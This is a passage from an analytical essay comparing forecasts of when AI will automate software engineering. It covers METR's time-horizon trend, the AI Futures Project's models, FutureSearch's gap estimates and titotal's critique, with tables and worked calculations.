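METR's own extrapolation is the simplest version of this view. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against the models' release dates, found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, and extended the line to one month of work, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching that horizon is mid-2029. A hand calculation gives nearly the same date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A horizon of 167 hours is 170 times as long, which takes 7.4 doublings, or about 4.2 years, and gives a date of spring 2029.

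They had two reasons for choosing a month. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also take roughly a month to learn the basics of a job and start being useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn context on the job as they do.

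Neither reason shows that such a system could replace a laboratory's engineers. Ngo's argument concerns a system that outperforms people at a month's work of any kind, whereas METR's trend line projects a system with a 50% chance of success on month-long software tasks. Kwa and colleagues noted that their forecast covers only software. They wanted to know when AI might produce large economic value or become capable of catastrophic actions, which is a different milestone from the superhuman coder.

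They also said the date holds if the trend continues and if progress on METR's tasks carries over to real software work. To test it, they randomly varied the data thousands of times, changing inputs such as the choice of tasks and the human times, and got an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper gives the interval's upper end as mid-2031 in one place and mid-2030 in another. The interval leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between the tasks and real work, which they thought accounted for most of their uncertainty. If progress followed the faster trend of 2024–2025 instead, a one-month horizon would probably come in 2027 or even late 2026.

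Researchers still use the method. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year. It leaves out horizons above 16 hours and describes its dates as extrapolations, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

### From six months of real work to ten years on METR's tasks

Lifland and Jurkovic extended METR's trend to forecast when the superhuman coder will arrive. Their time-horizon-extension method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and doubles it about every 4.5 months, with a large chance that the doublings get faster, until it reaches the required length. The simulation then adds about four months for the system to become fast and cheap enough. The benchmarks-and-gaps method adds 6.9 months for this, but METR's agents were already about five times as fast as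 people and perhaps five to ten times as cheap, so less time is needed here. Both methods treat AI's help with research and the lead of companies' internal systems in much the same way.

Lifland estimated the required horizon in two steps. He first asked what horizon a superhuman coder would need on real work if the best engineers, with strong incentives, set the human times. He estimated six months, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He thought an AI system that can fairly consistently do six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon under a week was very unlikely to be enough.

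He then raised this to ten years on METR's tasks (one month to 1,200 years), because those tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback and because the people METR timed were slow, since they lacked context and were not always experts in the task. He could support the second reason with METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, though he expected familiarity to matter less on long tasks, where a newcomer has time to learn the codebase. Some of METR's scoring rules are also stricter than a real employer would be, which gave him a reason to lower the requirement.

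Lifland thought it possible that an AI system would need to score 1,200 years on METR's scale before it could do a few months of real work. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that the figure is a reading on that scale. It would sound absurd as the length of a plan that the system had to carry out.

The ratio between his two answers is the k of the formula above. It is 20 at the median, about 4 at the low end and 100 at the high end. Lifland didn't say how much of the 20 came from missing difficulties and how much from slow human times. If the slow times explain a factor of two, a factor of ten remains for the missing difficulties. That is 3.3 doublings, or 15 months at a steady 4.5 months each, which roughly agrees with the 17.6 months he gave the five gaps that cover the same difficulties in the benchmarks-and-gaps method. If the slow times explain a factor of ten, as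 the contractor data might suggest, only one doubling remains. That takes 4.5 months, about a quarter of the 17.6.

Jurkovic estimated the horizon directly on METR's scale, so his figures need no conversion. His median was 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to two working years (4,000 hours). The human participants had a horizon of about 90 minutes by METR's method, so he thought AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once it reached the same horizon. He considered ten years a sensible upper bound. He expected AI with a horizon of even one month to automate large parts of AI research and development with a little input from colleagues.

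The first of these arguments is weak, because people scored 90 minutes largely by giving up on hard tasks. The AI Futures Project says they were unwilling to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay, and that the low score doesn't reflect a limit on human ability. Jurkovic's last argument is more plausible, but a system that automates large parts of the work with some help is not yet a superhuman coder, which has to do all the coding.

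Lifland's threshold was about 80 times Jurkovic's, yet both forecasts had a median in 2027. A steady doubling time would have put them more than two years apart. Starting from 15 minutes, Jurkovic's threshold is 10 doublings away and Lifland's is 16.3. At 4.5 months per doubling, reaching them takes 45 and 73 months, which gives dates of the end of 2028 and spring 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching them takes 29 and 37 months. AI's help with research shortens both times further.

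So a higher threshold makes up for missing difficulties only if the later doublings take an appreciable time. Lifland's factor of 20 adds 19 months to the forecast in the steady case but less than five months in the accelerating case, which is less than he allowed for poor feedback alone in the other method. A forecaster who believes both that doublings will speed up and that real work has large hidden difficulties would have to raise the threshold much further to reflect both beliefs.

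### Stage one of the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, kept the single threshold but made the horizon depend on effective compute instead of extending the trend over calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would need to train an equally capable model with today's methods. It grows when companies train with more chips and when they find better methods. A method that gives the same performance with half the computing power counts as a doubling of effective compute.

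Stage one of the model dates the automated coder in three steps:

1. Estimate how effective compute has grown and is growing with human researchers alone, and use this to turn the trend of horizon against date into a trend of horizon against effective compute.
2. Extend that trend until the 80% horizon reaches the required value, and read off the effective compute at that point.
3. Simulate the growth of effective compute, including AI's help with research, and find the date when it reaches that amount.

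An example with invented figures shows the effect of the change. Suppose the best 80% horizon is one hour, an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), and the horizon doubles whenever effective compute triples. The horizon has to double 11 times, so effective compute has to grow by 3¹¹, or about 177,000 times. This takes 5.2 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 7.5 years if investment slows and it grows only fivefold a year. Extrapolating the horizon over calendar time would give 5.2 years in both cases.

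*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the horizon to compute in a similar way. Its equation for algorithmic progress is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where A is the level of the algorithms and E the computing power spent on researching them. Dividing by A shows that the proportional growth rate is A^(−β) · E^λ, which falls as the algorithms improve unless E keeps rising. A slowdown in compute therefore slows the horizon twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. In its main version the model leaves research labour out, so AI workers can't speed progress up. The AI Futures Model includes both labour and computing power.

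The required horizon is still a guess in the newer model. Lifland's rose from ten years in April 2025 to about 125 years, even though the automated coder is a less demanding target than the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo's was three years. In a comment on the post, Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, called both values "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years and said this was a big part of why he had set his own value lower. Another commenter defended the high values as an allowance for tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how engineers pick up on the job.

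In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the cut to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model, was. In the same update, his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but most of that change probably had other causes. A threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, which is about six months at his current estimate of four months per doubling, and less if doublings speed up. He had also shortened that estimate from 5.5 months, and the forecasting model now included new data. Lifland's median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update reports no change in Lifland's threshold.

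It was reasonable for Kokotajlo to learn from Opus 4.6. If a model with a horizon of hours is already very useful to engineers, it is more plausible that a horizon of one year is enough to replace them. Still, he changed his threshold because a model impressed him, and he had no measurement of how horizons relate to the automation of a laboratory's coding. In his note in the December post, he admitted that he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on the trend and didn't know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether AI would need a horizon of 100 years.

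The table shows how far each threshold lies beyond 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Forecaster and date | Target | Required horizon | Reliability | Doublings beyond 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Large economic value from software work | 1 month (167 hours) | 50% | 3.4 |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 1.5 months (about 250 hours) | 80% | 4.0 |
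| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 10 years | 80% | 10.3 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | About 125 years | 80% | 13.9 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | 3 years | 80% | 8.6 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | 1 year | 80% | 7.0 |

### The case for a single measure

The time horizon has years of data behind it, and most of the seven gaps have almost none. Its tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so moderate errors in measuring how long each task takes a human hardly change the slope of the trend. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors published a note for METR on what people should and shouldn't conclude from the time horizon. He still stood by the slope, a doubling every six to seven months, and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon, which he now put at 2030. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds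 doesn't matter for either.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the measure as a common currency for very different kinds of task, and takes the clear trend as a sign that it measures something real. Progress on a single benchmark usually ends before long because the benchmark saturates, whereas a horizon can keep growing as long as someone supplies longer tasks. The AI Futures Project follows a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. By that rule, a trend that began in 2019 supports forecasts into the early 2030s but not thirty years ahead, and the project says it would never confidently extend the trend that far.

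Some forecasters also have a substantive reason to think task length is the right measure. Lifland told AXRP that when the team began writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI systems were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, meaning work that takes many steps over a long period. If that is the main missing ability, a list of separate gaps mostly describes the same weakness several times, and task length measures it directly.

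The method needs fewer guesses, but it combines the doubtful judgements into one very uncertain number, which leaves the forecaster no better informed. Lifland's April interval for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400. That is 13.8 doublings, which would take more than five years at a steady 4.5 months each. His interval for the feedback gap, the widest among the gaps he estimated mainly by judgement, covers less than four years.

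### What a time horizon doesn't show

A single threshold also hides which difficulty is holding AI back. Suppose that in 2029 the best system can do very long self-contained projects but can't work in an undocumented codebase. A forecaster with a list of gaps can say which milestone AI has failed to reach, while a forecaster with one threshold can only say that the horizon needs to be longer, whatever the system's weakness is. This makes the threshold hard to refute and gives AI researchers little idea of what to measure next.

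It is also unclear what the long horizons mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. According to the METR note, an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project with no feedback. The note concludes that there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which the AI works back and forth with a person. The difference matters for the automated coder, because a laboratory that has replaced its coders with AI has fewer people left to give feedback.

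Horizons also vary between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other domains, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision is poor. Software engineers also look at plots and graphical tools. If both horizons doubled every seven months, computer use would be three to four years behind coding, and models couldn't do a job that needs both abilities until the weaker one was good enough. A forecaster could set a higher threshold to allow for this delay, but only if they already knew about the weakness and its size.

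The note gives several more reasons for caution:

- **The error bars are wide.** Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
- **Length doesn't always predict success.** On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, had no correlation with the model's success rate. The note's author didn't know why.
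- **A horizon is not a measure of automation.** Some work is worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.
- **The longest tasks have the weakest data.** If METR's estimates of their length are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

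The 80% horizon, which both AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model use for their thresholds, has a problem of its own, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. On that curve it equals

h / 4^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness. Take a system with h = 4 hours and β = 0.86, whose 80% horizon is 48 minutes. Suppose that its successor does just as well on short tasks and better on long ones. The curve gets flatter, and the fit might now give h = 5 hours and β = 0.7. The 80% horizon would then fall to 41 minutes, although the successor is at least as good at everything. Kokotajlo raised the same problem but guessed that it makes little difference in practice. It should matter less for a trend across many models than for a comparison between two.

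*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) casts doubt on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relation is close to linear. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

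This partly helps the case for extrapolation, since the best models are now well past the flat stretch. But a doubling time that includes the years when models crossed it may be too short for future doublings. Nobody can yet check whether there are other flat or steep stretches between 16 hours and the thresholds in the table. Kokotajlo worried that METR might stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and to time people on.

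By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had itself come to give more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI raises coders' output, than to the time horizon. It did so partly because it is clearer what value of uplift corresponds to an automated coder. It kept the time horizon in its forecast mainly because uplift is harder to measure.

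## The view that the gaps are larger and partly unknown

A forecaster can accept the benchmarks-and-gaps method and still reach a much later date. FutureSearch's forecasters, who co-wrote *Timelines Forecast* with Lifland and Jurkovic, used the same seven milestones and adopted Lifland's range for when RE-Bench saturates. But their model's median date for the superhuman coder was January 2032, three years later than Lifland's. Their overall forecast, which also accounts for factors outside the model, had a median of November 2033.

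Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, explains the disagreement in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025) by naming four gaps that his team thought would take much longer to cross: engineering complexity, feedback loops, cost and speed, and "other". The table gives every estimate in 2024-months, and FutureSearch's column combines two forecasters' views.

| Gap | Lifland: median | Jurkovic: median | FutureSearch: median and 80% interval |
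|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Engineering complexity | 3 | 3 | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Feedback loops | 6 | 3 | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialization | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Other | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Almost all of the extra time in FutureSearch's forecast comes from the four gaps that Schwarz names. Its time-horizon gap is the smallest of the three, so its later date does not come from doubts about that trend.

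### Large codebases

Lifland and Jurkovic treated the size of a code change as another kind of time horizon, with its own doubling time, and estimated that the engineering complexity gap would take three months to cross. FutureSearch estimated 11 months. Schwarz argues that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 is a different kind of work from making small changes, and that it is too far outside the data to extrapolate with much confidence. If AI developers need a new training method for such work, they may also need synthetic data (artificially produced training examples) showing what a good change of that size looks like. His team allowed considerable time to get this working.

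FutureSearch adds in its notes in the forecast that an AI system might have to understand a million lines of code to make the necessary changes. FutureSearch was also unsure how much harder it is to find and fix bugs in a large project than to write a new project of the same length.

A forecaster can reach FutureSearch's median of 11 months without assuming that this is a different kind of work. If only the size of the files matters, Lifland's own method gives about seven months, or 14 without his final halving, and 11 lies between those estimates.

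The interval fits FutureSearch's argument less well. Its upper end is 14 times its lower end, compared with 36 times for Lifland's interval. Forecasters who think the data can't support an extrapolation should have been less certain than Lifland, but by this measure FutureSearch's forecasters were more certain.

### Feedback and the time it takes to make training data

The largest disagreement is about feedback loops, for which FutureSearch estimated 18.3 months, while Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates average 4.5. AI systems learn from human raters, from models that imitate human raters, or from automatic checks such as unit tests. Schwarz doubted that approaches like Best-of-K would help much and thought longer time horizons would solve less of the problem than Lifland and Jurkovic expected.

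He offers a "rough intuition" about training data. Suppose a software project takes people six months. To train an AI system on such projects, developers need either examples of good work or a way to judge the system's attempts. Without automatic tests, people have to produce the examples or check the attempts themselves, and either could take about six months. It is then hard to see how developers could build a system that does the project in much less than six months.

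The argument implies that one round of training takes at least six months, which is much less than 18. Projects can run in parallel, so a company can get 500 examples in the same six months. The delay gets long if developers need several rounds and each depends on the results of the one before. Three rounds would take 18 months, which matches FutureSearch's median, although Schwarz doesn't derive the median this way.

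Even six months may be too high. Checking a project is often faster than doing it, though some flaws in a training pipeline only show up after months of use. Companies also have records of projects their engineers have finished. The feedback milestone involves projects that take about one month, not six.

Measuring the gaps in 2024-months is also a problem. Such a gap takes less calendar time to cross as AI speeds up research, but a person who needs six months to check a project still needs six months. If FutureSearch is right about this bottleneck, part of the feedback gap should be a fixed delay in calendar time, at least until AI systems can do the checking.

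FutureSearch's notes give a further reason unrelated to training data. Real projects have dozens of stakeholders whose goals are unclear and keep changing, so an AI system would need a good memory and an understanding of what the whole organisation wants. The notes also list reasons for optimism. Planning skills should be good by this stage, and coding for AI research is a narrow field in which progress without easily obtained feedback is more plausible than in general.

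The two sides' ranges are closer than their medians suggest. FutureSearch's interval runs from 1.7 to 58 months and Lifland's from 0.8 to 45. If FutureSearch had taken the geometric mean of its two ends, as Lifland did, its median would be 9.9 months, a little over half the median it stated. So both sides thought crossing this gap could take anywhere from a month or two to several years, and they disagreed mainly about where the median falls within that range.

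### Cost and speed

Schwarz expected the fall in prices to slow to about tenfold a year, from the 50-fold or more that Lifland relied on. At tenfold a year, a 30-fold fall takes almost 18 months.

The notes in Lifland and Jurkovic show how FutureSearch arrived at 13.5 months. Its forecasters considered three cases:

- Costs need to fall only 30-fold, because the speed comes along with the savings. At 50-fold a year this takes about 10.5 months.
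- The system starts at human cost and human speed, and has to become both 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster. This is equivalent to a 900-fold fall in cost, which takes about three years at tenfold a year. The forecasters thought this was too conservative.
- The system is already five times as fast as a human, so it needs only another sixfold gain in speed. The total is then 6 × 30 = 180, which takes about 27 months at tenfold a year (the notes give 29).

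The median is closest to the first and most optimistic case, but it has held up better than Lifland's 6.9 months. Lifland and Jurkovic's December 2025 correction, which counts both the extra speed and the extra copies, is about 14 months. FutureSearch had already considered both requirements in April. The two sides now mostly agree on this gap.

### The "other" gap

FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months for difficulties outside the six named gaps, while Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates averaged 4.3 months. The reasons listed in the forecast for the 14.7-month estimate repeat FutureSearch's reasons for the feedback gap word for word, so they don't separately support it.

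Schwarz does give communication between agents as a reason. Humans choose the research direction for the superhuman coder, but even on a well-defined project like speeding up a kernel, a team of agents has to make many smaller decisions, such as which approach to try first, which agent does which part and how to combine the results.

This difficulty is real, and it matters more for a target that involves thousands of agents than for a single system. But it overlaps with the gap for parallel projects, which FutureSearch estimated at only two months. Once forecasters have identified a difficulty, they can also give it its own milestone and size. The "other" gap should then cover only difficulties nobody has identified yet.

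### Gaps that appear only after the others are crossed

In April 2025 a critic of AI 2027 objected more generally that people aren't good at judging which abilities a task requires, so when AI crosses the gaps on their list, they find more. The critic saw no reason to accept these seven gaps and pointed out that the list leaves out coming up with new ideas. Companies also train their models with benchmarks in mind, so abilities that no benchmark measures probably improve more slowly. Some of the knowledge that work depends on is informal and local, and it may be impossible to build a benchmark for it.

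Lifland replied that new ideas don't seem very necessary for superhuman coding, and that AI can already produce them to some extent. He also thought it had generally been clearer with earlier benchmarks that an AI could solve them and still be far from superhuman coding. But he agreed that forecasters should learn from cases like chess, which people once thought only a general AI could master.

He is right about new ideas, because the definition of the superhuman coder excludes them. His point about earlier benchmarks is weaker. The distance between chess and general intelligence is obvious only in hindsight, since some people once expected chess to require general intelligence. RE-Bench is much closer to the job in question than chess was, which is a reason to expect fewer surprises, though still some.

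A simple model shows how large the "other" gap would have to be to answer the objection. Suppose the named gaps add up to S months, and that crossing any gap reveals new difficulties worth a fraction r of its size, which then reveal more in the same way. The total is

S + rS + r²S + … = S / (1 − r).

Lifland's six named gaps add up to 37 months, and "other" brings the total to 42.5, so r = 0.13. FutureSearch's figures give r = 0.20. If r were 0.5, the named gaps would make up only half of the real distance, and Lifland's total would be 74 months, almost the same as FutureSearch's. His "other" gap would then have to be 37 months. His interval for that gap, 1 to 30 months, implies about a 1-in-13 chance that it is at least that large.

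So the method can represent undiscovered gaps, and someone who thinks the list misses half of the distance can enter a larger number, but the method doesn't provide a way to choose that number. Neither team estimated r from past cases, for example by checking how many later obstacles appeared on old lists of what AI couldn't do. The size of the "other" gap also needs regular review. If AI crosses three named gaps and forecasters still need as large an "other" gap as before, the critic is probably right. But AI may also cross an undiscovered gap without anyone noticing, because the training that helps with long projects or vague instructions also helps with other things.

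### How much the larger numbers change the date

Replacing Lifland's "other" gap with FutureSearch's raises his total by 9.2 months, from 42.5 to

42.5 − 5.5 + 14.7 = 51.7 months.

Using FutureSearch's figure instead of Lifland's would delay his date for the superhuman coder by nine months at the 2024 pace of progress. But in the model, AI progress speeds up as AI crosses the gaps, from slightly above the 2024 pace at saturation to almost five times that pace at the superhuman coder. A month of progress at the 2024 pace therefore takes about half a calendar month on average, and the delay shrinks to about five months. Starting from Lifland's median saturation date in early 2027, this rough calculation gives autumn 2028 with his figure and early 2029 with FutureSearch's. The first date is close to his published median of December 2028.

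The medians understate the effect because both estimates are skewed. Both ends of FutureSearch's interval for "other" are almost exactly twice Lifland's. If both estimates are lognormal, Lifland's mean is about 13 months and FutureSearch's is about 26.

The same calculation with the total of all FutureSearch's medians, 74.6 months, gives early 2030, still almost two years before its published median. Part of the difference probably comes from the model's slowdown after about 2028, since more of a longer path falls in the slow years. FutureSearch may also have expected less help from AI. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) point out in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* that real experiments can take weeks, months or years, which they consider a significant bottleneck for automated research.

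Factors outside the model moved the overall median from January 2032 to November 2033. Schwarz mentions government intervention, geopolitical crises such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and setbacks at individual companies. Companies might also put other goals ahead of superhuman coders, and Schwarz and colleagues noted that OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI. They argued that a slower path gives governments more time to step in. If so, larger gaps delay the superhuman coder both by adding technical work and by making intervention more likely.

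### Whether FutureSearch has changed its view

Schwarz has moved his forecast slightly earlier. In October 2025 he still saw "(light) evidence" for the slower view. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), he judged that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on using coding agents to speed up its own research, and noted that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic had all moved their forecasts later. He also placed himself earlier than FutureSearch's median. The other forecasters' changes are weak evidence about the gaps, because some of the forecasts were for different milestones and some changes came from corrections to the forecasters' models.

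In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), Schwarz moved his forecast for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. He still thought the bottlenecks were real but had begun to doubt that they would slow development much. Most of his reasons were events that had closely followed the AI 2027 scenario, including conflict between Anthropic and the US government and a new Anthropic model that had become a capable hacker as a side effect of getting better at coding. He didn't revise the size of any gap, so 75 months remains FutureSearch's published estimate.

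He may have expected to move his forecast further. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the published forecasts of well-known researchers and finds that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Schwarz added that he felt he knew which way he would revise his forecast next, and that a forecaster who feels this way should take it as a reason to revise now.

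In an interview from about July 2026, which The Transcript Desk published in *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Schwarz called the AI 2027 story "generally correct" and his forecast of something like superintelligence around 2031 "roughly stable". In that story the superhuman coder comes before superintelligence, so either he now expected the coder before 2031 or he was using the terms loosely.

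## The view that the numbers have too little support

FutureSearch argued that several gaps should be larger, while titotal, the physicist who found the inconsistency in the engineering gap, questions whether anyone has good grounds for the numbers at all. For *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, titotal read both the forecast and the roughly 300 lines of code behind it, and Lifland checked the critique for factual errors. titotal argues that a model's complications need justification, because without it forecasters can easily build in the answer they want. By that standard, titotal considers the benchmarks-and-gaps method in many ways worse than simply extending the time-horizon trend, although Lifland trusted the simpler method less.

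Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in June, and AI Futures Project published a longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected most of the criticism.

### The ceiling of the RE-Bench curve

titotal objects that the forecasters had to assume a ceiling of 2.0 for their RE-Bench curve because the data couldn't reveal one. The formula for a logistic curve, the S-shaped kind they fitted, shows why:

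score(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the score rises, and m is the date when it reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the score is almost exactly

L · e^(−km) · e^(kt).

A forecaster can therefore estimate the growth rate k and the product L · e^(−km) from early scores, but not the ceiling L and the midpoint m separately. Doubling L and moving m later by ln(2)/k gives nearly the same early curve.

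Two curves can have the same early growth but different ceilings, say 1 and 2. When the curve with the higher ceiling reaches 0.33, the other is at 0.29, and ordinary noise in the scores could hide the difference. When the higher curve reaches 1.5, the other is at 0.86 and close to its ceiling.

When titotal let a fitting program choose the ceiling for RE-Bench, the result implied that scores were already close to their maximum. titotal didn't believe this and offered it as proof that the data can't settle the question. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the fitted ceiling was about 0.5, although METR's reference solutions score 1.0 by definition. They preferred an estimated ceiling to one they knew was wrong. They were right to reject the fitted ceiling, since the best score by the end of 2025 was 1.13, according to Epoch AI, which is more than twice as high.

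Even so, 2.0 may have been a poor estimate. Lifland and Jurkovic drew the ceiling from a bell curve with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The December reply defends this choice by citing METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores and the scores people had already reached. But the midpoints of METR's estimates average only 1.67. If the ceiling drawn is below 1.5, the score that counts as saturation, AI never saturates the benchmark. Lowering the mean from 2.0 to 1.67 raises the share of such draws from about 2% to about a quarter.

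The forecasters had written that the ceiling hardly affects the date, since changing it by 0.25 moves the date by around half a year. titotal pointed out that they had tested only ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 saturation would never happen. In December the forecasters added the words "within this range" to their claim. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, treats the ceiling as a nitpick, because a maximum of 3 instead of 2 would be a fact about the benchmark and change nothing important. This argument holds for ceilings far above 1.5 but not for ceilings close to it.

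S-curves can mislead even when the ceiling is known. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, cannot exceed 100%. The record was 72% when forecasters predicted the best score for the end of 2025, and some of them argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was 88% and the actual result was 81%, a gain of 9 points rather than the expected 16.

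### Saturation dates entered by hand

The choice of ceiling matters less than it seems, because the simulation uses the forecasters' ranges for the saturation date instead of the curve. titotal found no function in the code that involves RE-Bench data. The curve's 80% interval ran from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland's range was much wider, and Jurkovic's began and ended earlier.

titotal first called this a falsehood, believing that the write-up didn't mention the hand-entered ranges. In fact they were in a table in the part about RE-Bench, and titotal had looked for them in the later summary. titotal apologised for the word but still thought the text gave readers the impression that the curve fed into the simulation.

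The AI Futures Project accepted that the text was unclear and added a sentence saying that the curve informed the ranges but was not their only basis. It defended the practice itself. Lifland thought the curve left out too much uncertainty, and he had good reason to widen its interval, which reflected only doubt about the ceiling.

Jurkovic's range is harder to defend. According to the write-up, the curve probably overestimates the rate of progress slightly, because the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record. That is a reason to expect saturation later than the curve predicts, but Jurkovic's range is earlier. titotal reports that Jurkovic's most likely date was in mid to late 2025, before the curve's interval begins. Zvi also thought Jurkovic's forecast was unreasonably fast.

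An outside forecast supports Lifland's median of early 2027. The 13 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, gave a median of 31 March 2027.

This objection mostly concerns presentation. The gaps start at saturation, so a change in the saturation date moves the superhuman coder's arrival by roughly the same amount. Using the middle of the curve's interval would make Lifland's date about half a year earlier and Jurkovic's a few months later.

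### Restarting the horizon trend in the future

After saturation, the method extends the time-horizon trend from a new starting point. The forecasters had to guess when AI would reach saturation, and what the longest horizon, its doubling time and the speedup in research would be by then. titotal accepts that a RE-Bench score could be evidence about the horizon, but sees no reason why it should be evidence about the doubling time. METR's data already give a present-day horizon and trend, so a forecaster could start there and leave RE-Bench out.

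When titotal plotted Lifland's median values with a steady doubling time, AI progress seemed to freeze for two years and then start again. The medians do look odd, because they imply that doublings slow down before saturation and then suddenly become twice as fast. The 80% horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, and Lifland's median for saturation, about 22 months later, was 2.7 hours. That is 3.4 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. But he thought the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months in March 2025 and would double every three months after saturation.

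The explanation in the December reply removes most of the problem. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, top experts set the human times. METR timed slower people, so the same AI system has a horizon perhaps five times longer on METR's scale. Lifland's 2.7 hours then becomes nearly 14 hours. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes 5.8 doublings at about 3.7 months each, which is between 4.5 and 3 months.

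The same correction makes Jurkovic's forecast less consistent. His median forecast put saturation only a year away, at a horizon of about 2.4 hours, or 12 hours on METR's scale. To reach 12 hours in a year, the horizon would have to double every 2.1 months, which is faster than the three-month doubling time he expected after saturation.

titotal also objected that the forecasters used the shorter doubling time in every run of the simulation, including those in which doublings aren't supposed to speed up. The AI Futures Project agreed that this wasn't ideal, but said that the horizon step didn't matter much to the result. That is difficult to accept, since the step makes up 18 of Lifland's 42.5 months. With five doublings at 4.5 months instead of three, it would be 7.5 months longer at the 2024 pace of progress. In calendar time the delay is about four months, because the model has AI speeding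 up research.

Leaving out RE-Bench altogether can move the date in either direction. The first milestone requires a horizon of about 89 hours in expert time, or about 450 hours on METR's scale. These are the median times to reach it from early 2025, before any help from AI:

| Route to the first milestone | Steady doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Through RE-Bench saturation | 37 months | 34 months |
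| Directly from the 15-minute horizon | 49 months | 31 months |

In the steady case, the direct route is a year longer than the route through RE-Bench because it keeps the forecasters' initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The RE-Bench route is based on the assumption that doublings will have become faster by the time the benchmark is saturated.

Zvi partly defends the step, arguing that AI starts to speed up research only when using it for machine learning tasks is better than not using it, and that saturation is a practical marker for that change. But the simulation has a separate input for the effect of AI on research, and the value of that input at saturation is another guess. The forecasters thought algorithms would then be improving 5% to 60% faster than in 2024.

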